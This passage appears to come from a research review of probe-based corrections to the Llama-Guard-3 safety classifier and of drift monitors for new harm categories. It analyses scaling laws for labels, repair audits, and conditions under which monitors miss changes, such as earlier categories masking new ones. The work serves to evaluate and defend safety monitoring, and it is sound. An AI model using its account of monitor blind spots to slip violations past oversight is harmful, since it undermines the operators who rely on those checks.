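Three further experiments suggest why.

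- A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on prompts from its own sources, close to the probes. The original datasets can evidently be separated without much understanding.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each prompt and kept its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still flagged about 79% of these harmless prompts from AdvBench. When GPT-4o reworded them, the probe correctly passed 96%.
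- The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as the question about killing a Python process.

The training data encouraged these shortcuts. The harmful prompts came from one dataset and the ordinary prompts from another, so any difference between the two collections, even in phrasing, predicted the label. Sandoval and Topcu draw their safe and unsafe exchanges from the same datasets and keep all responses to a prompt in the same split, so the probe can't score well on the test set by memorizing prompts. Their probe also predicts whether a verdict is correct, rather than whether a prompt is harmful.

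To test the objection, a control replaced the hidden state with features of the text and kept everything else the same. The features were up to 50,000 words and word pairs and 50,000 short character sequences, each weighted by how distinctive it was. The control caught between 7% and 56% of the violations the classifier had missed, depending on the classifier and dataset, compared with 29% to 81% for the hidden state. The smallest difference in any of the six cases was 21.6 percentage points.

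The probes are unlikely to be only counting words, because a word-counting model performed much worse on the same exchanges. This control doesn't rule out subtler shortcuts, since a hidden state can represent the general form of a request, or the combination of an alarming topic and a reply that isn't a refusal, without representing whether the assistant agreed to do harm. The test and training exchanges also came from the same datasets, whereas the probes that Wang and colleagues tested failed mainly when the source or phrasing changed.

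The matched exchanges described earlier would also be a better test here. A probe that enforces the clause should reverse a safe verdict on a bare agreement to a harmful request, but not on a refusal, a safe redirection or an agreement to a harmless request.

### How many labels a probe needs

The correction used thousands of labels, and an operator will want to know whether fewer would do. Wu and Wei measured how a probe's error falls with the number of labels and the size of the model it reads. They define error as 1 − AUROC. With *N* for the model's size in billions of parameters and *D* for the number of labels, their two laws are

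lowest error: *E*(*N*) = *A* *N*^(−α)

error with *D* labels: *E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*).

A probe trained with no labels has an error of 0.5, equal to chance. More labels reduce the error towards *E*(*N*), which is lower for larger models. The constants *A*, α and *B* depend on the task and the model family.

One of their six tasks uses the policy-violation data mentioned earlier, which pairs content with a single clause in each example. There are 46 clauses and about 1.5 million examples, nearly half from PKU-SafeRLHF. Because every item of content appears with both a clause it violates and one it doesn't, a probe can't succeed by recognising harmful content alone. This avoids a weakness of public safety data. On 14 public datasets Wu and Wei checked, a classifier given only which words occurred had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00.

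Larger models helped least on the policy violation task. For the Qwen2.5 family, *A* is 0.129 and α is 0.162, so doubling the model's size lowers the floor by only 11%. Halving the floor would take a model about 72 times as large, compared with about five times for recognising harmful requests. Wu and Wei suspect that the labels are noisier than in the other tasks, because these labels mix human votes, listed categories and language-model judgements. Their formula also fits this task less closely than most and is typically off by 0.04, so the measured label counts are a better guide than the fitted curve.

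| Task | Labels for an error of 0.20, 7B model | For 0.15, 7B model | For 0.10, 7B model | For 0.10, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 96 | 330 | 920 | 120 |
| Agreement with a false claim | 870 | 1,400 | 3,000 | 780 |
| Policy violation | 2,600 | 11,000 | 220,000 | 88,000 |

The task about agreement with a false claim is the closest match to the commitment-to-assist clause. In each pair, the assistant gives the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right", and the label depends on whether the user's claim was true. When an assistant merely agrees to help, its reply may also be the same every time, and the verdict depends on what the user asked. A 7-billion-parameter model needed about 3,000 labels to reach an error of 0.10 on this task, far fewer than for policy violations in general. The comparison is loose because judging a fact differs from judging a request, but it suggests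 planning for a few thousand labels for this kind of clause rather than a few dozen.

Sandoval and Topcu's probes did better than expected from the policy-violation row. With about 7,400 training labels, the probes on Llama-Guard-3 had an error of 0.05 on PKU-SafeRLHF, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model in Wu and Wei's study needed about 11,000 labels to reach 0.15. The two errors measure different things, because Sandoval and Topcu's probes can learn one fixed rule from a policy that never changes, while Wu and Wei's probe has the much harder task of relating each item to whichever clause appears beside it. Wu and Wei also used base models with no safety training, while Llama-Guard-3 had already learned to recognise many kinds of harm.

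The more demanding design would be more useful to an operator whose policy changes often, because a probe that responds to the clause in the prompt might not need new labels for every edit. Its performance on a new clause is unknown, because Wu and Wei tested the probe on new content but trained it on labelled examples of all 46 clauses.

In their other experiments, a simple probe on the last token did better than one that reads every layer and every token when labels were few. On the truth task, which asks whether a statement is true, the more complex probe overtook the simple one at around 10,000 labels or more for the Qwen2.5 models. That supports Sandoval and Topcu's choice of a simple probe for a dataset of this size. Their choice of the final layer seems less well supported. On the same task, the best layer for Qwen2.5 models was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network,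 and for the 7-billion-parameter model its error was 0.049 lower than the last layer's. A classifier fine-tuned to output a verdict may store the relevant features in different layers, but an operator can try several without collecting more labels.

For an added clause, the number of labels covering the mistakes the probe has to find matters more than the total number of labels. A random sample of 7,000 exchanges may contain only a handful of bare agreements that the classifier passed. An operator could have the judge label more exchanges that combine a harmful request with a safe verdict and no refusal, since that is where missed violations of the clause will be. The operator would then need to calibrate the probes on a separate random sample of ordinary traffic. Otherwise the probes would overestimate how likely violations of the clause are, because they were more common in the enriched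 training set, and would reverse too many correct verdicts.

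## Tests of the correction on harm categories it had not seen

The probes learn from labelled exchanges, as the classifier did, so the correction could share the weakness it is meant to fix. If none of the probes' labels cover fraud, for example, the probes may not correct the classifier's mistakes about fraud. Sandoval and Topcu tested this in a simulated deployment where new categories of harm gradually entered the traffic. A monitor raised an alarm for every category that arrived alone, but the repairs that followed changed recall very little.

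### Ten withheld categories

Sandoval and Topcu simulated traffic using WildGuardMix, with Llama-Guard-3 as the classifier and GPT-5-Nano as the policy judge. They withheld ten of the dataset's harm categories when they trained and calibrated the probes. Each stream began with 2,000 exchanges from the remaining data. Over the next 19,000 exchanges, the share from one withheld category rose steadily from zero to 30%. The judge applied the same written policy throughout.

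The classifier may already have been trained on these categories, even though the probes had not. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the classifier's model card, lists 14 categories used in its training, including close counterparts to violence, fraud and cyberattacks. The list covers only two kinds of disinformation: false information about elections and false claims that damage a living person's reputation.

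Some categories may not have been entirely new to the probes either. WildGuardMix contains both plain harmful requests and adversarial versions rewritten with jailbreak tactics. Sandoval and Topcu call the withheld sets "adversarial subcategories", which leaves open whether plain requests on the same subjects stayed in the probes' training data. If they did, the test partly measured how well the probes recognize familiar harms in new wording, which is easier than recognizing new harms.

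### An alarm without labels

The probes give every verdict a probability of being correct. The monitor counts how many verdicts score below 0.5 and how many score below 0.95, with separate counts for safe and unsafe verdicts. The correction reverses verdicts that score below 0.5. The 0.95 count is more sensitive because it also includes verdicts with only a small chance of being wrong. Neither count requires labels from the judge.

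Each count updates a running total. In the usual form of such a test, a low score adds log(*p*₁/*p*₀) to the total and any other score adds log[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)], which is negative. Here *p*₀ is the normal share of low scores and *p*₁ is a higher share that the test should detect. The total can't fall below zero, and the test raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

Suppose *p*₀ is 10% and *p*₁ is 15%. A low score then adds 0.405 to the total, and any other score subtracts 0.057. At the normal rate, the total keeps falling back towards zero. If 15% of scores are low, it climbs by about 0.012 per exchange on average. If only 12% are low, it still tends to fall, so the test will probably miss a change that small.

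Sandoval and Topcu ran each category with ten random seeds, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. When the alarm was raised, the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, and the medians for individual categories ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%. About 420 exchanges from the new category had gone through by the time its share reached 11.5%.

The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams (16%) without a new category. Sandoval and Topcu had set its thresholds to allow false alarms in up to 30% of such streams. But the 90 streams were random variations on one composed stream, so the 16% rate is weak evidence of how often the monitor would raise false alarms on other traffic.

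A simpler monitor, which compares the recent distribution of the classifier's own confidence scores with an earlier sample, did about as well. It also detected the new category in all 100 runs, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean streams. Because a monitor that doesn't use the probes can also detect a new category, detection is weak evidence that the probes judge that category correctly.

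Another monitor, which counted low-confidence verdicts, raised an alarm in all 90 clean streams. In the data used to calibrate it, 6.1% of verdicts were low-confidence, compared with 7.3% in later clean traffic, and this small difference made the monitor useless.

The probe-based monitor can also miss errors. Its average correctness score equals the share of correct verdicts only while the probes are calibrated to current traffic, and a new category can break that calibration. If the probes give high scores to wrong verdicts on the new category, the counts don't rise and the monitor raises no alarm.

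### What counted as a repair

After an alarm, the judge labels 300 exchanges, which include the new category at the share it had reached. Sandoval and Topcu call this an audit. They refit the probes with the new labels and test them on a separate set of 300 labelled exchanges. The repair passes if recall has fallen by no more than five points from its level before the new category arrived, and over-blocking has risen by no more than five. If it fails, they add another 300 labels and try again, up to four audits in total.

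This succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them after the first audit. The median number of labels used was 600, including the test set. When the number of audits was limited only by the available data, 87 episodes succeeded. The other 13 never passed, even with 1,817 to 3,720 labels.

Many of these successful repairs improved recall little or not at all. Recall rose in only 44 of the 79 accepted cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight. The median change was 1.4 points, equivalent to catching one more violation in a test set with 72 violations.

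The test required only that the system stay close to its earlier standard, and many systems may have been close enough already. Median recall before repair was 0.792 in the episodes where repair succeeded and 0.706 in those where it failed. Sandoval and Topcu give the earlier standard for one episode, a recall of 0.81, which set the minimum to pass at 0.76. If the other standards were similar, the typical accepted system already met the recall requirement before its probes were refitted. The paper doesn't report how many of the old probes would have passed.

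The acceptance test was also small. One set of 300 contained 47 violations, so each missed violation lowered recall by 2.1 points and the tolerance was about two misses. A system whose true recall was still 0.81 would fall below 0.76 on such a set about one time in six. Luck affected some outcomes. When Sandoval and Topcu repeated the episodes with different audit samples, five that had failed now passed within the original label limit, and three that had passed failed.

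The next table sets the results for each category beside its closest match in Llama-Guard-3's training.

| Withheld category | Closest training category | Repaired with up to four audits (of 10) | Repaired with all available data (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Violent crimes | 8 | 7 |
| Fraud | Non-violent crimes | 10 | 10 |
| Cyberattacks | Non-violent crimes | 9 | 10 |
| Toxic language | Hate | 7 | 7 |
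| Defamation | Defamation | 9 | 10 |
| Stereotypes | Hate, in part | 7 | 9 |
| Mental health | Suicide and self-harm, in part | 8 | 7 |
| Material harm from misinformation | Specialized advice, in part | 9 | 10 |
| Sensitive information | Privacy, for personal information | 6 | 10 |
| Disinformation | Elections, in part | 6 | 7 |

Defamation may not have a true match in WildGuardMix. Rao and colleagues list no defamation category for it, and Sandoval and Topcu may mean its category for encouraging unethical or unsafe actions. The first four categories have the clearest matches, and 34 of their 40 episodes succeeded in each experiment. For the other six, 45 of 60 episodes succeeded with up to four audits and 53 of 60 with all the data. A category's familiarity to the classifier therefore doesn't consistently predict whether a repair will pass.

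None of these results measures recall on the new category alone, which would answer the original question most directly, but it can be roughly estimated for the episode with the published standard. The new category made up 13.7% of that episode's test traffic. If half of those exchanges were violations, as WildGuardMix's pairing of refusals with compliant answers suggests, they supplied about a third of all violations. With that share, and recall of 0.81 on the older categories, recall on the new category would be about 0.76 if overall recall were 0.792, and about 0.50 if it were 0.706.

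The correction may therefore lose little effectiveness on some new categories and a lot on others. The lower estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the failed episodes had unlucky test sets.

An audit also contains few examples of the new category. If the category makes up 11.5% of the audit, 300 labels include about 35 exchanges from it, and most of those aren't violations the classifier missed. But a shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation, because in the 13 episodes that never passed, the median change in recall between the first 300 labels and all the available data was zero.

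### One fine-tuned classifier

When repair fails, the operator can fine-tune the classifier itself. Sandoval and Topcu tried this once, on a disinformation episode that had used all 3,720 available labels without passing. They trained Llama-Guard-3 on 480 of those labels with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

Fine-tuning raised the classifier's own average recall from 0.763 to 0.825, but over-blocking also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%. The probes were then refitted, and four systems were compared on 2,820 held-out exchanges, 573 of them violations. To pass, a system needed a recall of at least 0.7605 and an over-blocking rate of at most 6.9%.

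| System | Recall | Over-blocking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.764 | 4.7% | Pass |
| Original classifier with refitted probes | 0.784 | 3.3% | Pass |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.803 to 0.852 | 6.5% to 8.5% | Fail with four of five seeds |
| Fine-tuned classifier with refitted probes | 0.792 | 3.3% | Pass with all five seeds |

The original classifier passed on this larger set both with and without refitted probes, so fine-tuning was not clearly necessary in the episode chosen to show the need for it. On a new test set of the usual size, the original classifier with refitted probes caught 35 of 47 violations, one too few to pass. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the small test set explains the failure and that the experiment doesn't establish that fine-tuning was necessary.

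When both classifiers used refitted probes, fine-tuning added only 0.8 points of recall, which means it caught about five more of the 573 violations. The probes removed most of the extra over-blocking but also much of the extra recall. Fine-tuning did little damage elsewhere, and the net change on 1,290 exchanges set aside to check for forgetting was never more than four verdicts.

An operator may need more labels for a reliable acceptance test than for the repair. Measuring a recall of about 0.8 with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 400 violations. That means labelling about 2,550 exchanges if violations are as common as in that 300-exchange test set.

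### When one category follows another

Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences in which a new category arrived after each successful repair. The monitor then treated the earlier categories as normal traffic. The sequences had four, three, three, two and zero successful repairs. Three ended when a repair failed. The other two ended when a category raised no alarm: fraud, which arrived fifth in one sequence, and material harm from misinformation, which arrived fourth in the other. Both categories had raised an alarm in all ten runs when they arrived alone.

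Earlier categories can hide later ones by raising the normal share of low scores. If *a* is the new category's share of traffic and *f* its own share of low scores, then

increase in low scores = *a*(*f* − *p*₀).

Suppose *f* is 40%. If *p*₀ is 10%, a new category that makes up 11.5% of traffic raises the share of low scores by 3.45 points. If earlier categories have raised *p*₀ to 30%, the new one would have to make up 34.5% of traffic to have the same effect, which is more than the simulation's maximum. In the sequence where fraud raised no alarm, earlier attack categories already made up 54% of the traffic that the monitor treated as normal.

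An audit happens only after an alarm, so without one the operator gets no labels that could show whether the new category is doing harm. Labelling a small random sample on a fixed schedule would give her some protection against this.

The acceptance standard can also fall over time, because the recall measured after each accepted repair becomes the standard for the next one. Four repairs could therefore lower recall by 20 points in total and still pass every test.

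### Real traffic and new clauses

The simulation added one labelled category at a time to recorded traffic on a fixed schedule. Real changes can be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied a monitor of classifier scores much like the simpler one that Sandoval and Topcu tested. Its false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on varied production traffic unless he recalibrated it on representative data. He also notes that his test streams mostly replace harmless prompts with harmful ones, so an alarm shows that the scores changed, not that the classifier became less accurate.

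Changes over time can also be too narrow for a general monitor to detect. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used public comments in date order instead of inserting a category. Measures of attacks on identity groups changed, but a monitor of the overall text raised no alarm. Updating the model on selected difficult examples raised its recall on toxic comments from 0.845 to 0.878. The comments came from people, not AI assistants, and the identity measure relied on human annotations, which an operator may not have for live traffic.

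Violations may also be much rarer in practice. If 1% of exchanges are violations, a random test set of 300 will contain about three, and missing one of them lowers measured recall by 33 percentage points. An operator would have to search for likely violations to label and correct for that selection when estimating recall.

A newly written clause raises a different problem because it can create violations without any change in the traffic. When an operator adds the commitment-to-assist clause, replies such as "Sure, I can help with that" become violations. The classifier's verdicts and the probes' scores stay the same because neither the exchanges nor the models have changed. Adherence to the new policy falls without the monitor detecting any change, so the operator has to start the audit herself.

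Sandoval and Topcu could test this with the data they already have. They would train the probes under a content-only policy, with bare agreements labelled "safe", and then switch to the policy with the clause. They would measure recall on the clause after each audit, with extra bare agreements among the labelled exchanges, to see how quickly the new labels overcome the old ones.
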